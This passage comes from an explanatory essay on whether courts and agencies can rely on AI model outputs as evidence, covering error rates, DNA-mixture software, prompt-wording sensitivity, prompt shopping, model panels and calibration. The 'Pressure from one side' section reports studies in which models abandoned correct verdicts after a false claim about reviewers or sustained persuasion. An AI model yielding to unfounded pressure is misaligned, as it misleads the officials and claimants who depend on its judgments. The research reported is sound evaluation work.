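| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged claims, or about 28%, are fraudulent. The vendor could truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

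The calculation can also be done with odds. A flag is 19 times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one (95% ÷ 5%). Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 38 to 98, which is again a probability of about 28%. If the agency ran the model only on claims its staff already suspected, and 20% of those were fraudulent, a flag would be right about 83% of the time.

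A judge who hears that a model is 95% accurate should therefore ask for both error rates and for the share of fraudulent claims among those the agency used it on. A flag that is right 28% of the time may justify telephoning the claimant, but it is far too unreliable to justify stopping the payments.

Baker and Hobart report an accuracy of 86% for the FBI's facial recognition software, meaning that the right person appeared somewhere in a list of at least 50 candidates 86% of the time. Nearly everyone on such a list is the wrong person, so the figure does not show how likely any one candidate is to be a match.

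### Published tests and written standards

Peer review can catch problems that an error rate does not reveal. Baker and Hobart describe a Stanford program that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis and did better than doctors. Other scientists found that it gave higher scores to images from portable X-ray machines. Hospitals use those machines on patients who are too ill to move, so the program had partly learned to recognize hospital patients. A test on more X-rays from the same hospitals might have produced an excellent error rate without exposing this problem.

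Baker and Hobart find it hard to imagine credible peer review without access to a system's algorithm, internal weights and data. Requiring this access would rule out nearly every commercial language model, which seems too strict. Reviewers without it can still check how the testers chose and scored the test cases, and can change irrelevant details in those cases to see whether the model's answers change.

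A bigger difficulty is that developers replace models faster than journals publish studies of them. Williams cites two well-known studies. One found that general-purpose models answered 58–82% of case-law questions incorrectly, and the other found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. The models in both studies are several generations old, so quoting these figures against a current model would be unfair. Relying on last year's good results to vouch for this year's product would be just as unfair of a vendor, because a 2026 study that Williams also cites found that newer models did not always invent less than older ones.

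Vendors' benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, may not test the work a model would do on a real case. Even LegalBench, a good public benchmark with 162 tasks from 36 sources, mostly covers tasks such as identifying the type of a contract clause. A high score on short, clean passages is weak evidence that the model can find the one important entry in a 500-page scanned medical record.

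One solution would be for reviewers to approve the test instead of the result. Researchers would publish how they chose and scored the cases, keep the cases private, and run the test on every new version of the model. Williams mentions a proposal by law librarians for a benchmark that would be rerun every quarter.

The error-rate factor also covers the standards that control how people operate a method. Baker and Hobart note that these are mostly voluntary for AI. DNA laboratories have many more written standards, but the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence* (2025), another chapter of the judges' handbook, calls many of them "vague or vacuous" about how well a method must perform. One says only that laboratories should evaluate accuracy. A standard for a language model would be more useful if it stated a minimum score and the kinds of documents the score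 applies to.

### Whose acceptance counts

Baker and Hobart use facial recognition to illustrate the difficulty of the last factor, because many engineers and officials accept the technology but privacy advocates do not. The example mixes two issues, since someone can believe that facial recognition works and still object to the police using it. For reliability, the people whose acceptance matters are those who can know how often the method is wrong. For a model that values houses, these would be researchers who test models on valuations and appraisers who have compared its estimates with sale prices.

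Wide use is a poor substitute for a measured error rate. In surveys that Williams collects, roughly 40% of professional organizations were using generative AI organization-wide in 2026, and more than 60% of 112 federal judges, surveyed separately, had used at least one AI tool in their work. Yet 83% of companies' in-house legal leaders could not measure whether their spending on AI was working. They can report that a tool is convenient, but their adoption of it is hardly evidence that it is accurate. New York's court system lets its staff use AI but considers general-purpose models unsuitable for legal research.

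### Document review in lawsuits

For more than a decade, courts have accepted the use of software to judge which documents are relevant to a case. In a large lawsuit, each side must give the other its relevant documents, which may be scattered among a million emails. With technology-assisted review, lawyers label a sample of the emails as relevant or not, and software learns from the labels and sorts the rest. Two measures of the software's performance are recall, the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and precision, the share of its selections that are relevant.

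Suppose the software selects 50,000 of a million emails, and lawyers find that 40,000 of these are relevant, so precision is 80%. To estimate recall, the lawyers read a random 1,500 of the 950,000 rejected emails and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. That suggests the software missed about 9,500 relevant emails, so recall is 40,000 out of 49,500, or 81%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be between about 72% and 88%. Both sides can see this uncertainty and argue about whether to read a larger sample.

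Williams calls software-assisted document review the one area of legal AI with a solid body of evidence, and thinks three conditions made that evidence possible. The software sorted a fixed set of documents, people could check a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard was itself a rate, since nobody expects a party to find every email. He argues that generative AI meets none of these conditions. Checking a model's work can take as long as doing it, especially when the mistake is an omission. Each generated document is unique, so the usual statistics don't apply. And in a court filing, even one invented case is a serious failure.

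This argument is convincing for a model that drafts legal briefs, but less so for one that makes narrow assessments. Every fingerprint comparison is unique too, but researchers can still calculate an error rate over many comparisons if they know the correct answer to each. Similarly, a repair estimate is a single number that anyone can compare with the bill. The error rate is also one of the Daubert factors for expert evidence. Parties could therefore recreate much of what made document review measurable by asking models short questions with checkable answers rather than asking for essays.

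The precedent has limits, however. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first ruling to approve the method, the judge held that Rule 702 did not apply because the parties were using the software to search for documents, not to prove anything at trial. A lawyer who reads a wrongly selected email can discard it, whereas a wrong assessment of someone's fitness to work can cost that person an income.

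### DNA mixtures

DNA mixture software is a closer comparison, because prosecutors do use it to prove guilt. A swab from a door handle may contain DNA from several people, and it can be hard to tell which genetic features belong to whom. Analysts used to decide this largely by judgment, with inconsistent results, and many laboratories now use programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix. These programs calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by the probability of the same results if someone else did. The 19 in the fraud example is also a likelihood ratio.

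Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no sample has a single true ratio, because the ratio depends on the analyst's assumptions and the program's model. But scientists can test the program on DNA mixed from known donors, checking that it gives high ratios for the donors and low ones for everyone else.

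The definition of a likelihood ratio provides a stricter check. If a program's ratios are correct, the average ratio for people who did not contribute can't be more than one, because the probabilities in the denominator cancel out in the average. So no more than one such person in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. If the program gives ten in 1,000 a ratio that high, it is overstating the evidence. Researchers could apply the same check to a language model that expressed its assessments as likelihood ratios, if they had enough cases with known answers.

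A program that passes such tests may still be unreliable for some samples. Butler and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply general statements about reliability to a particular case, because reliability depends so much on how many people contributed to the mixture and how much DNA each left. A court needs test results from known samples of similar complexity. NIST said in its 2021 draft of the review that there was too little public data to assess the methods independently.

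According to a presentation by Cybergenetics, the company that makes TrueAllele, a Baltimore laboratory used the program in a Maryland murder case to analyze DNA from under a stabbing victim's fingernails and reported a likelihood ratio of 419 million. The defense objected that the laboratory had never tested the program on three-person mixtures in the 10:1:1 proportions found in this case. The judge admitted the evidence in 2025.

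That may have been reasonable if the laboratory had tested mixtures on either side of those proportions, since there is no obvious reason for a program to work at five to one and twenty to one but fail at ten to one. The same reasoning would be riskier for a language model, whose abilities can be oddly uneven. A model that reads both typed and handwritten notes well might still fail on a page that combines them.

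Cybergenetics counts 49 wins in 51 American challenges to TrueAllele's admissibility, along with eight peer-reviewed studies and 36 by laboratories. The studies are better evidence than the wins, because judges often follow earlier rulings. But in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) found that the company's chief executive, Mark Perlin, co-wrote seven of eight published TrueAllele studies. The eighth included thanks to him and two of his employees for their comments. A court should therefore want at least one good study by people who had no stake in the result, although developers have to test their own products and their involvement doesn't make the results wrong. Abebe and colleagues also mention a 2016 case in which two leading programs produced different conclusions about the same sample.

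### Reading the code or running the program

Defense lawyers have long demanded the source code of probabilistic genotyping programs. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes critics' complaint that companies use trade secrecy to shield the software from scrutiny. Cybergenetics replies that it gives out the mathematics behind its program, TrueAllele, and the software itself. Both may be true, since a person can run a program without being able to read its code.

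Judges can protect trade secrets while allowing an inspection. Baker and Hobart suggest sealing the records, and compare this with how courts handle classified information. Idaho went further for software that assesses defendants before trial. It opened the records behind this software to the public and barred its makers from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence in a criminal case.

Reading code can reveal programming mistakes, but Abebe and colleagues argue that it reveals little about how often a program gets the wrong answer. They would let the defense choose which inputs to test, such as mixtures like the one in the case, and what to measure, such as how often the program wrongly includes an innocent person. This is a good idea, but defense lawyers will look for the hardest inputs. The error rate they find will probably be higher than the rate in ordinary cases, so a judge should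 see both.

The argument for running the program is even stronger for language models, because an expert with a complete copy of one couldn't tell from inspecting it how it values a house. An opponent would usually learn more from 1,000 free queries to the exact configuration than from a copy of the model.

### What a decisive test would look like

Optimists reasonably reply to these difficulties that a model can work through thousands of test cases, which no human expert can do. A test on 5,000 files would measure an error rate of 3% to within half a percentage point. Courts regularly hear appraisers and physicians without knowing their error rates so precisely. Singh and Devi, who are otherwise wary of AI evidence, accept that a validated algorithm applies uniform criteria to every case. A party can also test the exact configuration it used, whereas a testifying firearms examiner has often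 not taken part in the studies the prosecution cites.

The main limit on this argument is that someone has to supply 5,000 right answers. A model's uniformity can also do harm. If a careless doctor gets 3% of assessments wrong, the errors may be scattered among patients of every kind, but a model's 3% could include nearly everyone with a particular rare disease.

For some tasks the correct answers are fairly easy to obtain, and a single study could come close to settling the question. To test estimates like the chatbot's $38,000 figure for the flooded house, a university could collect photographs and final repair bills for 1,200 flooded houses in the same region, from several insurers and with none of the material already online. Before running the model, the researchers would record its configuration and define success, such as an estimate within 20% of the bill. They would report refusals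 to answer separately so that nobody could hide them in the total. Experienced adjusters would estimate costs from the same photographs, because the realistic alternative to the model is an adjuster who also makes mistakes. Since some contractors pad their bills, a second contractor would price a random sample of the repairs.

Suppose the model came within 20% of the actual bill for 90% of the houses. With 1,200 houses, the margin of error on the 90% figure is less than two percentage points. If the $38,000 estimate is within 20% of the eventual bill, the bill is between about $31,700 and $47,500 ($38,000 divided by 1.2 and by 0.8). The judge would have a range that should contain the real cost about nine times in ten, which is more than most human appraisers can offer.

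The researchers would also need to report results separately for different kinds of damage. Photographs can't show mold behind a wall, so the model might come within 20% for only 60% of the houses where the worst damage was hidden. If the homeowner's walls were still closed when the insurer took its photographs, the 90% figure wouldn't apply to her house.

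## How much the wording of the question changes the answer

An error rate describes a model's answers to a particular prompt. The insurer could test its prompt on 1,200 flooded houses and report the results honestly, and the homeowner's lawyer could still give the same model the same photographs with a differently worded prompt and get a different figure. If rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changes the answer, whoever writes the prompt has some control over the evidence.

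### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a disability claimant's file says that she helps in a church kitchen for most of the day twice a week, but that her back hurts after two hours on her feet. An official asks a model, "Can she stand for six hours in a working day, yes or no?" The model answers no, so she qualifies for benefits. Another official asks, "Is she unable to stand for six hours in a working day, yes or no?" The model again answers no, so she doesn't qualify. Both questions are fair, but when the evidence is mixed, a model that leans slightly toward "no" will reject whatever the question proposes. Neither official would notice the problem without seeing the other's result.

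The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes even though nothing relevant has. If the agency asked both questions about 200 files and got contradictory answers on 18, the flip rate would be 9%.

Rewording the question is only one way to flip a model's answer. Running the same prompt again can also flip it, as can listing the options or arguments in a different order, asking a leading question ("Don't you agree that she can stand?"), or adding an irrelevant personal fact. Arguing for one side can too, but that case is different because a good argument should sometimes change the answer.

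There is some encouraging evidence that irrelevant personal facts may not change a model's answer. In Posner and Saran's simulated war crimes appeal, sympathy for the defendant swayed human judges but not GPT-4o. One appeal is a narrow basis for trusting a model with benefits claims, but an agency can easily test for this effect by changing the name on a file and running it again.

A flip rate means little without the number of runs used to measure it. If a model favors the same side in 95% of runs, two runs will disagree about 10% of the time, but a set of 20 runs will include at least one answer for the other side about 64% of the time.

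### Legal questions

In the best-known legal study, *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals in which the three judges had split two to one. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Then they asked three leading models of the time which party should win, 20 times per case, with the temperature set to zero to minimize randomness.

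Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave both answers at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so in 14 of 50 cases (28%). However, OpenAI doesn't let users lower o1's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why answers vary at temperature zero. One possible reason is that different servers add the same numbers in a different order, which produces tiny rounding differences. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a rounding difference could decide between them, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

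The instability is less serious than it sounds. A case counted as unstable if even one of 20 runs gave a different answer, and for GPT-4o and Gemini a disproportionate number of the unstable cases were close to unanimous. Experienced judges had also disagreed about every one of these cases. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found the legal analysis sound in all of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently, as a human judge might well do on another day. Still, a litigant who lost because of one run would have reason to complain if nobody had run the model again.

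In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether damage to a GPS device counts as damage to a car "accessory." They worded each question in nine ways. Some changes were small, like "no or yes" for "yes or no." Other versions asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was, or was not, covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one wording produced a different answer from the rest.

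This result is less serious than it looks, because one different answer among the nine wordings was enough to break unanimity. In one wording, the model had to say whether it disagreed that someone was *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to seven or eight of the nine wordings in 120 of the 138 disputes. But even without the four most troublesome wordings, the models were unanimous only about a third of the time. When the researchers changed "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered," the share of disputes that a large Llama 3 model resolved in the policyholder's favor changed by 46 percentage points.

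The models were mostly small or old. The researchers chose ones with little training beyond learning from text, to test Judge Newsom's argument that such learning captures ordinary usage. The results are therefore better evidence about his argument than about how a current chatbot would behave.

Jonathan Choi earlier tested Arbel and Hoffman's claim that models let courts estimate what parties to a contract intended "cheaply and accurately." He took five of their contract questions and generated 2,000 rewordings of each, compared with 20 in the original exercise. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found the answers varied considerably with wording, across models and across ways of reading their answers. Waldon and colleagues got opposite judgments of ordinary meaning from chatbots by making wording changes so subtle that a judge could make them by accident. They call this "prejudiced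 prompting."

### More recent models

Research on LLM-as-judge, in which one model grades another's output, covers newer systems. This grading resembles many official assessments because the grader reads some material and picks an answer from a short list.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing. For example, one version asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate." They also repeated each prompt unchanged, so that they could subtract the disagreement that would have occurred anyway. These are the results for three recent models and one older, smaller one:

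| Model | Same yes/no answer on a repeat | Same yes/no answer after rewording | Same 1–5 rating on a repeat | Same 1–5 rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99.0% | 96.0% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 84.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 94.8% | 90.4% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 66.8% |

Among models that answered consistently enough when the same question was repeated, rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points on yes/no questions about facts and 18 on ratings of a summary's coherence. Ratings have more possible answers, but they remained the least stable task when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories. An agency should therefore expect wording to matter much more when it asks a model to rate the severity of a claimant's pain from 1 to 5 than when it asks whether the file mentions a hip replacement.

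The order of the options also matters. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight models choose the better of two responses, then choose again with the order reversed. The smallest model changed its choice 32% of the time. More accurate models changed less often, but MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of four releases from one company, still changed 14.7% of its choices, no improvement on the three before it. A court shouldn't assume that the next version will fix the problem. A simple check is to run every comparison in both orders and treat a contradiction as no answer.

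### How much of the effect comes from the measurement

Hua and colleagues, as described by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from two common shortcuts in scoring the models. In one, researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word instead of reading its answer. In the other, software searches the answer for an exact phrase. A model that would answer "Under this policy, the damage is covered" could fail either test despite being right. Hua and colleagues found that results varied less between prompts when another language model scored the answers by their meaning.

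The objection has some force against *Prompting from the bench*, which relied on next-word probabilities, although the paper compared this method with extracting answers by hand and described the method as more robust. The objection is much weaker against *JudgeSense*, where the models had to answer with one of a few fixed labels.

The way a model scores responses can make its judgments inconsistent. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that when Llama 3.1 70B scored responses from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, the two methods contradicted each other 23% of the time. The figure fell to 15% with a finer scale and a calculation that used the probabilities of all possible scores. Two officials using the same model could therefore prefer different appraisals if one has it grade them separately and the other has it compare them directly.

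Random variation can also look like sensitivity to wording. If a model answers a close question differently from run to run, two wordings tried once each will often produce different answers even if the wording has no effect. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) correct for this by comparing separate runs of the same prompt. On one benchmark, the correction removed about 90% of the apparent wording effect for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

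The other main result from Feng and colleagues is that consistent answers across reruns can hide how much a model depends on the wording of the prompt. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6 from one to zero, disagreement between repeated runs almost vanished, while dependence on the prompt rose nearly fivefold. To see how this can happen, suppose a model says that a claimant can work in 60% of runs under one wording and 40% under another. At a normal temperature, its answers vary under both wordings, so anyone who runs the prompt a few times will see that the question is close. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, so every rerun says yes under the first wording and no under the second. The Llama 3 model in the table likewise gave identical ratings on every repeat but different ones a third of the time after rewording.

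The older studies probably overstate the effect of wording, but the effect remains when measured carefully. Judge Schopf's reruns in *Weber* could not have detected it.

### Pressure from one side

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, measured how often nine models changed their verdicts after edits to the prompt or challenges to their answers. The models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made judgments such as whether a text was toxic or whether an AI had written it. Trivial edits, like repeating the prompt or adding random characters to it, changed 2–9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. A single message falsely claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed changed about 27%. When another model argued against the verdict for up to ten turns, adapting its arguments as it went, 62–91% of verdicts flipped, depending on the task.

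How consistently a model answered a repeated question poorly predicted whether it would keep its answer under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the most consistent of the nine models when nobody challenged it, yet it changed its answer 44% of the time under sustained pressure.

The researchers chose borderline items, which raised the flip rates. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, flip rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as successful. The study had no human comparison group, and people also give way to false claims about what experts think. The three models that reasoned before answering changed their verdicts least. The researchers had switched reasoning off for the Claude and OpenAI models, so the high rates may exaggerate how easily someone could sway those models in normal use.

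Between 56% and 63% of the flips under scripted pressure went from a right answer to a wrong one, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that starts out right on 60% of the items and gives way at random will go from right to wrong in 60% of its flips. Still, the figures show that the models were bad at telling a sound objection from an empty one, which is most of what a judge does during oral argument.

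For courts and agencies, the practical danger is that an official could change a model's answer by questioning it repeatedly in private. An official who suspects that a claimant is exaggerating could challenge the model's first answer four times, then copy only the fifth answer into the file. Giving the model both sides' arguments in a single prompt is more reliable, provided that someone also runs the prompt with the arguments in the opposite order.

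### Prompt shopping

A lawyer has a duty to look for favorable evidence and can ask a model for any number of answers. Purushothama and colleagues use the term "prompt shopping" for varying the prompt until the desired answer appears.

Suppose fair prompts give repair estimates for the flooded house that average $38,000, with a standard deviation of $3,000. If the insurer tries 20 prompts and submits the lowest estimate, that estimate will typically be about $32,400. If the homeowner tries 20 and submits the highest, it will typically be about $43,600. The $11,200 difference comes entirely from selection, even though both printouts are genuine and both prompts look reasonable.

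Yes/no questions are no safer, because a party can keep rewording the question until it gets the answer it wants. If only one fair wording in ten produces that answer, and the wordings behave roughly independently, 20 attempts will produce it at least once 88% of the time.

A party can try 20 prompts for very little money, submit the most favorable answer, and delete the chats containing the rest. Parties already shop for human experts, but consulting 20 appraisers costs thousands of dollars, and each appraiser has a reputation to protect and may remember having said no. The error rate from a validation study doesn't account for this selection, because it describes the prompt that the researchers tested and not the most favorable of 20.

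### Fixed prompts, full disclosure and sets of wordings

One remedy is to settle on the prompt before anyone runs it on the disputed facts. The parties could agree on it, or the judge could choose. This works well for agencies, since a benefits office that uses one prompt for everybody can't adjust it to defeat a particular claimant. The prompt may still favor one side in every case, as "Is she unable to stand?" would, so the agency should test it in both its positive and negative forms on files where the answer is known. In a lawsuit, a party can try out wordings in private and then propose the one that most favors its side. A judge could counter this by having each side submit several wordings and picking one at random.

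Requiring parties to disclose every run would directly address shopping for a favorable answer, and the court ruling that treats an expert's prompts as part of his methodology lends some support to such a rule. The rule would depend heavily on honesty, because a party could disclose the full history of one account and experiment on another. It would still be worth having, because hiding runs in violation of a rule is riskier than not mentioning them when no rule requires it.

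Running a set of wordings depends less on trust. Each side might write five and could object to the other's. Someone would then run all ten at least twice, because a single run per wording can't separate the effect of the wording from random variation. For the house, the court would see the full range of estimates and an average that neither side had chosen. For a yes/no question, it would see whether the model answered yes under, say, nine of the ten wordings or only six. In their checklist for legal users, Waldon and colleagues similarly recommend trying multiple prompts and models and recording the settings.

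It is hard to decide which wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one prompt had accidentally reversed the meaning of "yes," which made every model look less stable. No independent reviewer has checked the 40 pairs of instructions in the current version. Lawyers would have more trouble because they have a motive to disagree. A prosecutor may think "Was the cashier physically restrained?" is equivalent to "Did the robber physically restrain the cashier by pointing a gun?", while the defense may not. An opponent could also include a confusing question to make a good model look erratic, but a judge can strike it like any other loaded question.

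### Why panels of models disappoint

Taking the majority answer from several models prevents a party from picking the one model that suits it. But the majority answer is more reliable than a single model's answer only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text often make the same ones.

The loss is easy to calculate. If *n* votes each have variance *v*, and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes would have variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

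*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine models with a correlation *r* of 0.5 count as 9/5, or 1.8, independent votes. Adding models hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here. A hundred such models would count as 1.98 votes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes had been independent. All nine were right on 290. These counts suggest that a unanimous panel could be wrong as often as one time in seven, though a judge might take its agreement as near certainty.

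A different panel of ten did somewhat better in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), providing the equivalent of about 3.5 independent votes. Polling one model repeatedly is the weakest approach. Yang and colleagues found error correlations above 0.94 when they sampled the same small Qwen model several times, and five votes raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Models' shared tendencies are a particular problem when the law has two defensible readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compares how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules didn't settle a point, the examiners split two to one between readings that were each internally consistent. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and only one came close to the minority's. The sample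 is small, but it suggests that a lawyer arguing for the minority reading could find most models against her even when one in three human experts agreed with her.

A panel of models is more informative when its members disagree. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the initial majority among the nine models was the best predictor of which verdicts would later change, better than whether a single model repeated its answer. An agency could run three models on every file and send split decisions to a person, but it should not treat unanimous decisions as settled.

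### What flip rate a court could ask for

A model can give consistent answers without being able to judge the cases. Three of the models in *Prompting from the bench* each gave the same answer to all 138 disputes when asked the standard yes/no question. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models whether AI-written advice in fields such as finance was safe, first in English and then translated into five other languages. GPT-4o Mini was 100% consistent because it gave every response the same verdict. Another model's verdicts matched 98.7% of the time, but its agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance. An agency that reports a low flip rate should therefore also report how often the model answers yes.

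A high flip rate, by contrast, can prove that a model makes errors, even without an answer key. If a yes/no question has one right answer and two equivalent prompts produce opposite answers, one of those answers is wrong. The average error rate across the two prompts must therefore be at least half the flip rate. MiniMax-M2.7 reversed 14.7% of its answers, so it must have been wrong at least 7% of the time on that test.

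A judge who would accept an error rate of 5% should therefore reject a tool with a flip rate above 10%, whatever its vendor says about accuracy. For yes/no questions of fact, a court could reasonably require a flip rate below 5%, since two of the three recent models in the table changed fewer answers than that after rewording, and the third changed only slightly more. A party could show this with the usual 95% confidence by running two wordings on 300 files and finding no more than eight changed answers. This standard would be stricter than what courts expect of people, such as the fingerprint examiners who changed about 10% of their conclusions on a second look. But testing a model on 300 files takes only an afternoon, so the stricter standard would add little work.

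The party should also show that rewording the question doesn't change the answer in its own case, because a tool that flips on 3% of files may flip on this one. If all ten agreed wordings produce the answer that the claimant can stand for six hours, the flip rate is no longer a reason to exclude that answer, and the parties can argue about whether it is right. If the answers split six to four, the court should give the tool's answer almost no weight.

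The same ceiling would make little sense for a question like whether an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. If there isn't, a flip need not be a mistake, and getting yes for six wordings and no for four may accurately reflect the language.

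## Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Suppose an official asks a model the same question in ten different wordings, and it answers each time that a disability claimant can stand for six hours a day. The answer is stable, but the official still doesn't know how likely it is to be right. The official can ask the model how sure it is, and it will usually give a number, such as 90%. If that number could be trusted, the official could accept the answers above some level and check the rest by hand.

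The law already requires different levels of confidence for different kinds of cases. In most civil cases, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, which means a probability above 50%. Some claims, such as fraud in many states, need "clear and convincing" evidence. Lawyers often put that at around 75%, though courts seldom give a number. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires a higher probability still.

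An agency can also use costs to set the confidence threshold above which it skips human review. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, sets this threshold at 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrong decision). If a review costs $200 and a wrong decision costs $2,000, the threshold is 90%. But if the answers the model gives at 90% confidence are right only 72% of the time, skipping the review saves $200 a case and causes an average of $560 in mistakes. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), on companies' legal responsibility for what their AI systems "know," similarly argues that a threshold is defensible only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

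### Three ways to get a number

When a chatbot is asked how confident it is, its reply is more generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, and the model may have learned how people express confidence without learning how often they are right. The number can also change when someone asks again. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), repeated ratings of the same question had a standard deviation of up to about 13 percentage points. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that the number depends more on how firmly a model has settled on its answer than on whether the answer is right.

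A programmer can sometimes read the model's next-word probabilities and take the probability of "yes" as its confidence in that answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with asking the model how confident it was, using about 2,500 questions from US medical licensing exams. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4o, the right answer had the higher stated confidence about 70% of the time and the higher word probability 87% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

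Those models were from 2024, and word probabilities are harder to interpret in models that reason before answering. Once a model has written "so the answer must be C," the probability that it gives "C" as its final answer is close to 100%, however bad the reasoning was. Some developers don't provide the probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini. Ordinary chatbot users never see these probabilities.

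The remaining method is to ask the question 20 times in new chats and count the answers. If 18 are yes, the confidence in yes is 90%. Anyone can do this, but like any rerun it measures consistency and not accuracy, as Schroeder and Wood-Doughty stress in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024). On the hard clinical problems in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, confidence measured this way was too high even for the best models in the study.

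### Calibration error and the Brier score

Suppose an agency tests a model on 200 closed files. The model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 72 of them are right. It gives the other 100 at 60%, and 58 of those are right.

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. The gap is 18 points for the 90% answers and 2 points for the 60% answers, so the calibration error is 10 points, which researchers usually write as 0.10.

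The Brier score is calculated one answer at a time:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

A right answer stated with 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so the 72 right and 28 wrong answers at that level add up to 72 × 0.01 + 28 × 0.81 = 23.4. The 60% answers add up to 58 × 0.16 + 42 × 0.36 = 24.4. Dividing the total of 47.8 by 200 answers gives about 0.24. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25, so this model did only slightly better.

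Suppose the law requires an answer to be at least 75% likely to be correct. Answers that the model gives with 90% confidence appear to pass, but only 72% of them are correct, so they should fail. An official who trusted the stated confidence would expect 10 mistakes in those 100 files and get 28.

Neither calibration error nor the Brier score is enough alone. The model was right on 130 of the 200 files, so if it had stated 65% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score would have improved slightly, to 0.23. But the official could not have used the stated confidence to decide which files to check. A vendor that advertises a low calibration error should therefore also have to show that the model is right more often when its stated confidence is higher.

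Small tests can also make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 90% confidence, the share of correct answers will typically differ from 90% by about five points by chance. *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by comparing each model's calibration error with the error expected from a perfectly calibrated model on a test of the same size.

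### Tests on legal questions

Saka, who works for a legal AI company, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked how likely it was that the court had found a violation. Claude had a calibration error of 16 points and a Brier score of 0.20, while GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of 21 points and a Brier score of 0.21. A simple program based on word frequencies was about as good as the models at distinguishing violations from non-violations.

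Part of the gap may come from how Saka chose the cases. The court found a violation in about 90% of the full test set, but in only half of the 200 cases chosen from it. A model calibrated to the usual rate would look overconfident on this sample, even if that calibration was reasonable.

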